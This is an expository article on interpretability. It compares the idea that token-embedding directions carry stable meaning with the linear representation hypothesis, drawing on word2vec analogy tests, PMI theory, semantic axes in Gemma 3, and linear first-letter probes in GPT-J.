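# Do directions in a transformer's embedding space carry symbolic meaning? Token vectors and the linear representation hypothesis compared

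## What is an embedding direction, and what do the two accounts claim?

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of text into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), alter the vectors over a series of layers, and use the result to predict what comes next. Researchers often study directions in the spaces these vectors occupy to find out what a model has learned. A direction might run from masculine words to feminine ones, or from hostile reviews to friendly ones, and moving a vector along it sometimes changes the model's output in the corresponding way.

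There are two accounts of why this works. According to the vocabulary-direction account, the vectors that a model stores for its words define directions with a stable, readable meaning. According to the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the properties that a model computes about its input are directions in its internal activity, whether or not any word names them. The two accounts are easy to confuse, partly because people use "embedding" for several different objects. Following one word through the model helps distinguish these objects.

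### One token's path

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. If "boat" is a single token, its identifier is a row number in a large table called the input matrix, and that row is the token embedding of "boat". The input matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each, according to *VASAE* (2026). The older GPT-2-small has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "boat" starts from the same row in "she rowed the boat" and "she missed the boat".

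That row is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "boat" can pick up something from "rowed". The feed-forward part then works on each position by itself. If norm stands for a rescaling step (more on it shortly), one layer does this:

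x′ = x + Attention(norm(x), and the same for earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(norm(x′))

These two lines add to x rather than overwrite it, so after the last layer the residual stream is the original token embedding plus everything the layers have added. The value of such a vector for a particular input is an activation. The matrices are weights, which stay the same for every input after training.

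To predict the next token, the model normalises the final activation and takes its inner product with each unembedding vector in an output matrix, which holds one such vector per vocabulary token. Each inner product is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the position of "boat", likely continuations such as "across" should score high, and "boat" itself usually should not.

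The name "unembedding" is a little misleading, because it suggests that the output matrix reverses the input matrix. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which a token's input vector goes straight to the output matrix. The best such a model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so there is no reason to expect the output matrix to be the inverse of the input matrix.

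Some recent models complicate this picture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model with hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses four. Each sublayer takes a weighted sum of the streams as input and adds a weighted copy of its output back to each one. Specifying a direction in such a model therefore requires saying which stream, or which combination of streams, it is in. The smaller models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have per-layer embeddings, and *TIDE* (2026) proposes supplying token identity at every layer instead of only at the input. Most of the evidence about directions comes from simpler models with one residual stream and one embedding lookup.

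### Direction, inner product and cosine

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by both lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A direction is a vector ignoring its length.

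Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and its final activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. Three tokens compete:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Inner product (score) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| ship | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| the | (2, 0) | 6.0 | 0.60 |

"The" has the highest score because its vector is long, even though it points furthest from the activation. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles all the scores but leaves the ranking and the cosines unchanged.

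In a real model, normalisation removes even the difference in length between a vector and its double. RMSNorm, the usual method in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). In general, before a learned gain rescales the individual coordinates, RMSNorm is exactly a projection onto a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions (*Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026). For Llama-3.1-8B the radius is 64. The older LayerNorm first removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1) and then does the same thing. The extra step seems to make little difference in practice. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the hidden vectors were on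 average at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1) anyway.

So each attention and feed-forward layer receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length. This is the main reason to talk about directions instead of points.

Length still matters when a layer adds a vector to the residual stream, because the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the mean length of the residual stream in a 46-layer Gemma model is about 940 at layer 0 and 42,900 at the final layer. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to the stream would turn it by about 47 degrees at layer 0 and by a little over one degree at the final layer.

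Cosines between words also depend on an assumption about geometry. If we multiplied all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and undid the change in the weights that follow, the network would compute the same function. But the cosines would change if the matrix stretched the space unevenly rather than just rotating it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine is evidence about a representation only relative to a chosen geometry. In the residual stream, that choice is partly constrained because RMSNorm depends on ordinary length, which a stretch would change. The concern is stronger for vectors elsewhere in the network, such as those that attention heads compare internally.

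### Four things called "embedding space"

The word "embedding" can refer to the rows of the input matrix or to the vectors of the output matrix, which have the same number of dimensions and belong to the same tokens. Some models use a single matrix for both, a practice called weight tying. GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters do this, whereas larger Qwen3 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 keep two matrices.

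When a model has separate input and output vectors for each token, the two are quite different. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in an untied version of OLMo-1B, a small open model. The average cosine was 0.012, about what unrelated vectors would give. It rose to 0.440 after the best rotation of one space onto the other, and to 0.574 after the best linear map. The two spaces therefore share some structure, but "the direction for *boat*" could refer to either of two directions in such a model.

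Elhage and colleagues note that people often call the activations at inner layers embeddings too, but prefer "residual stream" because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. By the middle of the network, for example, the vector at "boat" may include who was rowing. *The Life of a Token* (2026) traces the vector from the lookup to the final projection and shows that it keeps the same shape throughout. But two vectors of 4,096 numbers need not encode information in the same way, and Yao and colleagues point out that carrying a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map between the layers. The constant shape probably encourages people to treat all the layers as one space anyway.

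Lastly, search engines and chatbots use retrieval models to find relevant documents. These models compress a whole passage into one vector, called a sentence vector, so that passages on similar topics lie close together. Neither account is about these vectors, which belong to a different kind of system.

### Two kinds of information in "boat"

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the word "boat" to distinguish semantic content, which is information about meaning, from token identity, which is information about which token is present, including its spelling. The semantic content of "boat" includes the facts that a boat floats, carries people and may have sails, while its token identity includes the facts that the word has four lower-case letters, starts with *b* and rhymes with "coat". A model needs semantic content to represent what boats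 do and token identity to copy the word correctly.

Feucht and colleagues found that word meanings and literal tokens are partly separable inside Llama-2-7B. Some attention heads copy the meanings of earlier words, and others copy the literal tokens. The researchers added up the weight matrices of the 80 strongest heads of each kind and used each sum as a filter on the model's activations. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, counting a success when the nearest candidate was Beijing. The meaning filter raised accuracy from 47% on raw activations to 80%. The literal-token filter worked better for changes of written form, like turning "code" into "coding". The candidates were only the words in each task, so the percentages somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Still, the gap between filtered and raw activations is hard to explain unless much of the information in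 the raw vector is unrelated to meaning.

Two token vectors may be close because the words mean similar things or because they look alike, which matters for any claim that a token direction "has meaning". *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that token vectors cluster by written form in six trained models, some with tied embeddings and some with untied.

### The vocabulary-direction account in three strengths

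The weakest version of the account is an *identity claim*, which says that each vocabulary vector identifies its token. This is nearly true by construction, because the lookup gives every token its own row and the model scores each token using that token's own output vector. Random vectors would identify tokens just as well, so the identity claim alone doesn't show that the vectors carry semantic content.

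The stronger *axis claim* is that differences between vocabulary vectors carry meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) define it precisely in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. For a scale such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one token vector from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the results. A word's position on the scale is its cosine with this axis. For 301 words on 28 scales, positions in the token matrices of Gemma 3 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. Random vectors would not produce such correlations. However, Gemma 3 ties its matrices, using the same one for input and output. Lopardo and colleagues found that the shared matrix in the tied models they studied resembles an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix. If the same is true of Gemma 3, these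 axes may reflect how the model predicts words more than how it represents input words.

The strongest claim, the *constancy claim*, is that an axis keeps its meaning in every context and at every layer. Kozlowski and colleagues stress that token matrices consist of weights, so the relations in them do not depend on a particular text and influence everything the model computes. This is right about the token vectors that enter the first layer, but it does not follow that the kind–cruel axis has the same meaning at layer 20.

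The best argument for constancy is that the residual stream is additive, so nothing overwrites the token embedding. Elhage and colleagues observe that information persists in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it, but they also found hints that some components delete information by adding the negative of what is already present. The stream's growth also weakens the argument. In the Gemma measurements above, a vector as long as the whole stream at layer 0 would be about 2% of the length of the final one, so it could survive intact and still have little influence on the final direction.

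### The linear representation hypothesis, and where the accounts part

In the LRH, a feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that the model represents and may use, such as that the text is in French, that a review is favourable, or that the code has a security flaw. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the version in which each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. The model may need a lot of non-linear computation to work out whether a feature is present; only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a model uses and the weak form only some, a difference that more formal versions define more precisely.

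The vocabulary-direction account is about fixed weights, and its directions come from words. The LRH is about activations, which change with the input, and its directions need not correspond to words. For example, OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned from records of Othello games. Its vocabulary consists of moves, so no token means "this square is mine". Yet *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes (simple linear classifiers) could read the state of the board from the model's middle layer with 99% accuracy, provided the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

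The two accounts make nearly the same claim at the input and output ends of the network. Before the first layer, the activation at "boat" is its token embedding, apart from any position information, so an axis claim about the input matrix is also an LRH claim about the first activations. At the output end, unembedding vectors act directly on the final activation. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known proofs about linear representations apply only at this end. The clearest experimental evidence in their survey comes from the middle layers, and the reason for this is an open problem. The link to vocabulary is also weakest in those layers.

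Both accounts can be true of one feature. A model might store favourable–unfavourable as an axis among its token vectors and use the same direction for whole sentences at layer 15. But the LRH also allows a feature to have one direction at layer 5 and an unrelated one at layer 15, with neither near any axis between token vectors. Such a feature would refute the constancy claim but not the LRH. The strong LRH can also fail for a feature when the identity claim holds. The tokens "Monday" to "Sunday" each have their own vector, as the identity claim requires, but Lee and colleagues list work in which inner layers represent the days of the week as a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and if no single direction can represent the day, the strong LRH fails for that feature.

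## Do differences between word vectors capture relations between words?

In 2013, before the transformer existed, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined word vectors from a recurrent neural network, a kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation tended to have roughly the same offset, meaning the difference between the two vectors. The offset from "apple" to "apples" was similar to the offset from "car" to "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen".

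The same year, Mikolov's group at Google released word2vec, a fast method that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it in text. GloVe, a 2014 method from Stanford, also learns from how often words occur near each other. In both, each word has a single vector that doesn't vary with context, and there are no layers to change it. These vectors are well suited to testing the axis claim, that differences between vocabulary vectors carry meaning, but they can't be used to test the constancy claim, which requires comparing an axis across layers.

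### The analogy test

The standard test asks questions of the form "a is to a\* as b is to what?". The solver computes

x = b − a + a\*

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with x. Any word in the vocabulary can be the answer, so guessing scores almost nothing. There is one exception, which turns out to matter a lot: the rules bar a, a\* and b themselves.

According to *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Mikolov's test set has 19,544 questions. Of these, 8,869 are about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 are about grammatical form. One early version of word2vec answered 24% of the meaning questions and 64% of the grammar questions correctly. Another answered 55% of the meaning questions correctly.

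GloVe later reached about 75% overall, but Lee and colleagues point out that it scored under 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a 2016 benchmark with 40 relations rather than the original 14. BATS is divided equally among inflection (student–students), derivation (bake–baker), dictionary relations (sofa–couch, car–engine) and encyclopedic facts (Athens–Greece). *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that GloVe solved 59% of the inflection questions, 26% of the encyclopedic ones and only 8% of the derivation ones. (The paper prints these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, evidently fractions mislabeled as percentages.) Synonyms and antonyms are also known to be hard for the method.

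So the high early score came partly from an easy choice of relations. Rogers and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the vectors for the words in a question got further apart. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together because the two words occur with many of the same verbs, such as "sit", "sleep" and "drink". "Happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech, and their vectors are further apart. If offsets were constant, it is not obvious why long offsets should work so much worse than short ones.

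### What happens when "king" can be the answer

Suppose four words have these two-dimensional vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 1.2) |
| king | (4, 1) |
| queen | (4, 2) |

Then king − man + woman = (4, 1.2). The nearest word is "king", which is 0.2 away, while "queen" is 0.8 away. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking. "Queen" is the answer only because the rules exclude "king".

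"Queen" doesn't need to be in the right direction. If we move it to (4.8, 1), the step from "king" to "queen" is at right angles to the step from "man" to "woman", but "queen" is still the answer because it is the only word left. A real vocabulary has thousands of other candidates, but the same thing happens whenever the right answer is already the closest neighbour of b.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained word2vec on Wikipedia and a large collection of British web pages, then ran Mikolov's questions without barring any words as answers. The nearest word to x was b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%, so at most 2% of answers were correct. Rogers and colleagues similarly found that on BATS, b was the most likely answer and the intended word was no more likely than an arbitrary one.

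Linzen concedes that a person solving the puzzle would also rule out the question's own words. Excluding them still makes a correct answer weaker evidence about the geometry. To measure how much weaker, he compared the usual method with baselines that ignore or reverse the offset. For plurals, returning the closest neighbour of b was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Plural questions therefore mostly test whether a noun is close to its own plural.

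The offset does contribute, however. Across all the relations, the usual method scored 60% in one of Linzen's spaces, 36 percentage points more than the closest-neighbour baseline. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so the success there must depend on the offset. The rule against answering with a word from the question can also make scores too low. For example, the right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the rule forbids.

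Linzen also reversed the questions, because going from a state to a city uses the same offset as going from a city to a state, with the sign changed. Accuracy on US cities and states fell from 69% to 17%. This relation can't have a constant offset, because if Illinois − Chicago equalled Illinois − Springfield, Chicago and Springfield would have the same vector. Accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, but each country has only one capital, so the same explanation doesn't account for that drop.

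The two offsets in the toy example, (0, 0.2) and (0, 1), have the same direction but differ fivefold in length. Failing the unrestricted test is therefore evidence against constant offsets, but not necessarily against a shared direction, which is all the axis claim needs. A test for a shared direction should compare the offsets with each other. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) makes this case and proposes a separate measure of regularity for doing so.

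### From word counts to parallelograms

Word2vec is trained only on which words occur near which. Any regularity in the offsets between its vectors, such as king − man + woman coming out near "queen", therefore has to come from those statistics and the way the method compresses them.

Start with ratios. Here are some invented probabilities of finding two context words near each of our four words:

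| Context word | near king | near queen | near man | near woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| crown | 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

"She" is four times as common near "queen" as near "king", and four times as common near "woman" as near "man". "Crown" is equally common near both words in each pair. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences, so queen − king and woman − man both equal (log 4, 0). When the ratios match for every context word, the four rows of log-probabilities form an exact parallelogram in a space with one dimension per context word.

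The next step is to get from these long rows to short vectors. The usual measure of association between two words is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. PMI is 0 if the words are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Subtracting the PMI row for "king" from the row for "queen" gives the same result as subtracting their conditional log-probabilities, because the frequency of the context word cancels.

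Word2vec gives each word i a vector wᵢ and, in its original form, a second vector cⱼ for the word's role as context. Apart from adjustments for how the method samples words, its training objective is at its minimum when wᵢ · cⱼ = PMI(i, j) for every pair. If the vectors achieve this, and the ratios match as above, then

(queen − king − woman + man) · cⱼ = 0 for every context word j.

If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has a zero inner product with all of them, so queen − king = woman − man exactly.

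*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a relation to have a constant offset, given some assumptions about the two sets of vectors. The condition uses a shifted score, PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), and has three requirements. The score between the two words in a pair must be the same for every pair. For any two pairs, the score between the first words must equal the score between the second words, and the four words must lie in one plane. These are the requirements for a parallelogram, since the equal scores make opposite sides match and the shared plane makes the figure flat. Real word pairs won't meet these requirements exactly, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives explicit terms for the resulting error.

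The derivation wrongly assumes that the vectors can reproduce the whole PMI table. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) used 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, too few to preserve most of the table. Vectors built from the 200-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error solved only 8.4% of Mikolov's analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec. They did poorly because PMI is a logarithm that goes to minus infinity for words that almost never occur together, and the approximation uses its capacity to fit those pairs.

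They found a better target by approximating word2vec's training objective instead:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

This is close to PMI for weak associations but always stays between −2 and 2. Factorising it gave 66.3%, nearly as good as word2vec. According to the theory, training also picks up the patterns in M one at a time, largest first. On Wikipedia, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography.

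Karkada and colleagues then compared the offsets directly, which the analogy test doesn't do. For about 30 pairs per relation, the offsets behaved like random vectors with one strong component in common. As the model learned more patterns, it first captured more of this common component and later mostly added noise. A relation in word2vec is probably best summarized as a shared direction, of which any single pair gives a noisy estimate. This noise is a good reason to average over many pairs when building an axis.

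### Why the ratios should match

The derivation so far assumes that the ratios match. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose a reason for this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is feminine. Each attribute independently affects which words appear near it, so the co-occurrence of two words is a product with one factor per attribute.

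The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If a is the value of an attribute for one word and b its value for the other, each either +1 or −1, that attribute contributes

δ + η(a + b) + γab

to the PMI, where δ, η and γ are constants for the attribute. Now change a from −1 to +1, as in going from "king" to "queen". The contribution rises by 2η + 2γb. This depends on the context word, through b, but not on whether the first word is royal. The change is therefore the same from "man" to "woman", and the parallelogram is exact however strong or weak each attribute is.

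The model also explains why so few dimensions are enough. Eight attributes define 256 words, but their PMI table has at most nine independent dimensions. Without the logarithm, the table also contains products of attributes. The parallelograms are then nearly perfect only if the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the vectors have few dimensions.

Analogies between word vectors depend little on how often the paired words appear together. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from Wikipedia's statistics, one family of relations at a time, and accuracy on analogies hardly fell. Their model accounts for this result because the deleted entries are a tiny part of the co-occurrence table, and the position of "queen" relative to "king" depends on how both words relate to thousands of others.

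Attributes in real language are messier than in the model. The vector for a word like "bank" mixes the statistics of several meanings, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge, and some attributes form hierarchies. It's also hard to see which single attribute would turn "car" into "engine" and "sea" into "water", though BATS includes both pairs as kinds of part–whole relation. The model probably works best for the same relations as the analogy test.

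Some attributes have more than two values, such as the month of the year. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that this symmetry arranges the months' word vectors in a loop, which looks like a circle in its two main dimensions. The relation "one month later" is therefore regular, but its offset changes from month to month. On the circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. The same theory puts historical years on an open curve, from which a linear probe can still recover the date.

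The loop also reappeared after the researchers removed every co-occurrence between months, because words like "ski" and "beach" carry information about the time of year.

### What carries over to transformers

Word2vec only computes inner products of two vectors, so everything it learns about a word has to be in those vectors. A transformer can store much of what it learns in the layers after the lookup. It most resembles word2vec at the output, where it also computes scores as inner products. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation argument to this setting, with learned vectors for whole contexts as well as for words.

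Word2vec is trained on many examples of "red" and "blue" near the same words, but a passage of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice. Each long context therefore has just one observed continuation, and different contexts may share none. *Beyond Co-occurence* studies a small version of this problem, in which inputs share hidden attributes but each has its own label. The model's representations still grouped by attribute early in training. With enough capacity and training time, the groups disappeared and all the representations ended up equally far apart. So shared continuations can't fully explain the meaningful geometry, which may depend on when training stops.

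Large language models seem to keep much of this structure. Karkada and colleagues (2026) found the predicted curves for months and years inside language models, and a similar match for the map of US states. One possible reason, which they take from earlier work, is that these models learn pairwise statistics first and build more complicated ones on top. Frequency also matters, since a study of GPT-J and OLMo-7B cited by Lee and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

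A transformer's offsets may still be less clean than word2vec's. In Llama-2-7B, analogies worked well only after Feucht and colleagues had filtered the activations for meaning. But a transformer can use context to adjust a word's vector, which word2vec can't do. "May" is both a month and a common verb, and a static vector averages the two. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was the month, the activations for the months came closer to forming a circle as they passed through the layers.

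## What do a transformer's token embeddings encode?

A transformer's token embeddings could in principle be arbitrary labels, like catalogue numbers, because its layers can store what words mean. Each token would only need its own vector.

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, connect this possibility to meaning eliminativism, the view in the philosophy of language that words have no stored meanings and that speakers work out what a word contributes each time someone uses it. In the version for language models, token embeddings are placeholders, perhaps with some information about grammar, and attention supplies the meaning from context. If so, the identity claim would be true of token embeddings and the axis claim would be false.

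### Clusters of similar tokens

Grindrod and Grindrod tested this by using k-means to sort the 50,265 token vectors of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 768 dimensions, into 200 clusters. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

They then read through the results and set aside 74 clusters, mostly symbols, word fragments and variants of a single word. Another 67 clusters contained tokens clearly related in meaning, such as body parts, time zones, North American sports teams and words about smell. In some of the rest, the tokens shared a part of speech or an ending like "-ing".

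Tokens on the same theme often fell into separate clusters because of differences in written form, such as capitalisation. One cluster of colours and flavours included "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Beer", and another included "purple", "chocolate" and "tomato". "Violence" and "Chaos" were in one cluster of negative events, while "violence" and "massacre" were in another.

It's easy to see a theme in a list of words after the fact, so Grindrod and Grindrod checked their clusters against published ratings of words for five properties, including pleasantness and concreteness. For each cluster, they compared the spread of ratings with the spread in 100,000 random sets of the same size. In the cluster around "horrible" and "disgusting", 79% of the 340 rated words fall in the lowest three of eight bands for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words.

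By this test, 60 clusters were unusual in concreteness, 36 in the age at which people learn the words and 27 in pleasantness. Far fewer were unusual in how taboo the words are (six) or how much they sound like what they mean (nine). Altogether, 73 clusters were unusual in at least one of the five properties. Grindrod and Grindrod attribute two of the six taboo clusters to having too few rated words, and they warn that a cluster may reflect something that only correlates with a rating. But grammar and spelling alone are unlikely to explain why "horrible" and "disgusting" share a cluster while "fantastic" is in a different one.

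The placeholder hypothesis therefore looks wrong for RoBERTa. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that language models need a store of word meanings, but the clusters show only that RoBERTa has one. Experiments with frozen embeddings could test whether a model needs one. Because RoBERTa uses the same matrix for input and output, some of this structure may exist because it helps the model predict output words, rather than process input words.

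### Scales of meaning

Clusters show which tokens are close together, whereas the axis claim is about differences between them. The most careful test of it comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, whose method of averaging over pairs of opposites is, as a formula,

d = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

Here aⱼ⁺ and aⱼ⁻ are the token vectors of the jth pair, and N is 10. Dividing each difference by its length keeps one long difference from dominating the average.

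The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. These ratings correlate with the words' positions on the axes at 0.3 to 0.7, so each axis accounts for between about a tenth and about half of the variation in the ratings. An average of 24 opinions is noisy, so even a perfect axis wouldn't give a correlation of 1. The main results are for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

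Kozlowski and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the scales relate to each other. In the 1950s, psychologists found that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. For instance, when people call something soft, they also tend to call it kind. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the token vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scales along which the words vary most. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated and varied equally, three would account for about 11%.

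The first component was clearly good–bad, and the third was roughly active–passive. The second matched the human pattern less well. It ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy rather than strength. Many pairs of axes are almost at right angles, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Across pairs, the cosines correlate at 0.76 with how closely the two scales are related in the human survey.

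Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that this overlap is information about meaning rather than an accident of the coordinates, and that removing it distorts the scales. They tested the effect of whitening, which Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed as part of their causal inner product. Token vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and whitening evens this out by multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. After whitening, the average correlation with the human ratings fell by about 20%. This favors the original geometry for predicting what people think of words, but it doesn't settle which geometry the model's layers use.

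#### Moving a word along a scale

To test whether a word's position in embedding space affects the model, Kozlowski and colleagues moved token embeddings and then asked the model about the words. In one example, they added a vector pointing from "ugly" to "beautiful" to the embedding of "winter". The added vector was 35% as long as the embedding, and they scaled the result back to the embedding's original length. This rotates the embedding by about 19 degrees if the two vectors are perpendicular. When they then asked whether the model associated "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", its answer had shifted toward "kind".

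Across all pairs of scales, side effects increased with the cosine between the two axes. They reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model and were weaker in the larger models.

Part of this is arithmetic. If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving a vector by 0.35 along one moves it by about 0.1 along the other. The more informative finding is that the model's answers, produced after all its layers, also follow this arithmetic. This is fairly good evidence that the layers use the axes, at least for this kind of question.

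However, copying might explain some of this result. The answer words are the same opposites that define the axes, and Gemma 3 uses one matrix for input and output. Pushing "winter" towards "beautiful" therefore adds some of the output vector for "beautiful", which attention heads that copy tokens could pass on to the answer. That could make "beautiful", and related words like "kind", more likely even if the change had little to do with winter. The same pattern appeared in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which include models with separate matrices, so copying is probably not the whole explanation. But the experiment used only one form of question, so it can't show that the axes mean the same thing in ordinary text, as the constancy claim requires.

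### First letters

Token embeddings also encode spelling, which is surprising because a language model receives only a token's row number in the embedding matrix, not its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald showed in 2022 that non-linear classifiers could predict which letters a token contains from the embeddings of the open model GPT-J. MW and JB found in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* that linear probes do almost as well.

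In their main experiments, they trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to separate the tokens that begin with it from all the others. Each probe's 4,096 weights form a vector in the same space as the token embeddings, which gives 26 first-letter directions. They predicted a token's first letter by picking the direction with the highest cosine similarity to its embedding. This was correct for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens made up entirely of letters. GPT-J, given two worked examples in the prompt, named the first letter correctly for 96.7%.

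The 98.7% is probably a little too high, because MW and JB tested the probes on the whole vocabulary, including the tokens used to train them. Only 78 tokens begin with *x*, so a probe with 4,096 weights could memorise them. This is less of a concern for common letters. The 2,132 tokens with the highest cosine similarity to the S direction all begin with *s*.

#### Does GPT-J use the directions?

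A probe can find information that the model does not use. When MW and JB asked GPT-J whether a token contained a given letter and limited it to a one-token answer, it did little better than guessing and tended to answer yes to everything. The probes, however, could read which letters a token contained from the embeddings.

For first letters, they tested whether the model depends on the directions by altering the embeddings. If e is a token's embedding and p is the direction for its first letter, scaled to length 1, the altered embedding is

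e′ = e − k (e · p) p

With k = 1, this removes everything that e has along p. With k = 2, it reflects the embedding, so that it points as far away from p as it used to point towards it. The results were:

| Alteration | Highest-cosine guess wrong | GPT-J wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Removal (k = 1) | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| Reflection (k = 2) | 97.5% | 25.2% |

Removing the direction barely affected GPT-J. One reason is that the cosines can often still identify the first letter. A typical embedding has a slightly positive cosine with the direction for its own first letter and slightly negative cosines with the other 25. After removal, the cosine with the right letter's direction is zero, which is still the highest of the 26. The highest-cosine guess was therefore still correct after removal about three times in four.

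That explanation doesn't work for reflection, which made almost all the highest-cosine guesses wrong but only a quarter of GPT-J's answers. GPT-J must also have some other source of information about first letters. For a few tokens, such as "contact", it still gave the right letter at k = 29.

GPT-J's mistakes are better evidence that the directions matter. MW and JB increased k until each answer changed. The new answer was the token's second letter in 42% of cases, its third in 24%, and a letter not in the token in only 14%. If the alteration had just scrambled the embedding, we wouldn't expect the second letter to come up so often.

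MW and JB also added a multiple of a randomly chosen letter's probe vector to a token embedding, and GPT-J then gave that letter as the token's first letter in 94% of 300 trials. Most of the failures involved Q, X, Y and Z, whose probe vectors are shorter than the rest. When MW and JB made all the added vectors the same length, the success rate rose to 98%.

The meaning of a token often survives these changes. GPT-J stopped giving *h* as the first letter of "hatred" at k = 2, but it still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike at k = 10. At k = 40 it defined "hatred" as a person who doesn't belong to a particular group. Adding letters involves a similar trade-off. An added vector of length 0.3 almost never changed the answer, while one of length 1.2 almost always did but usually ruined the definition. The 98% success rate needed a vector of length 0.6, which is quite large, since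 token embeddings in GPT-J have a length of about 2.

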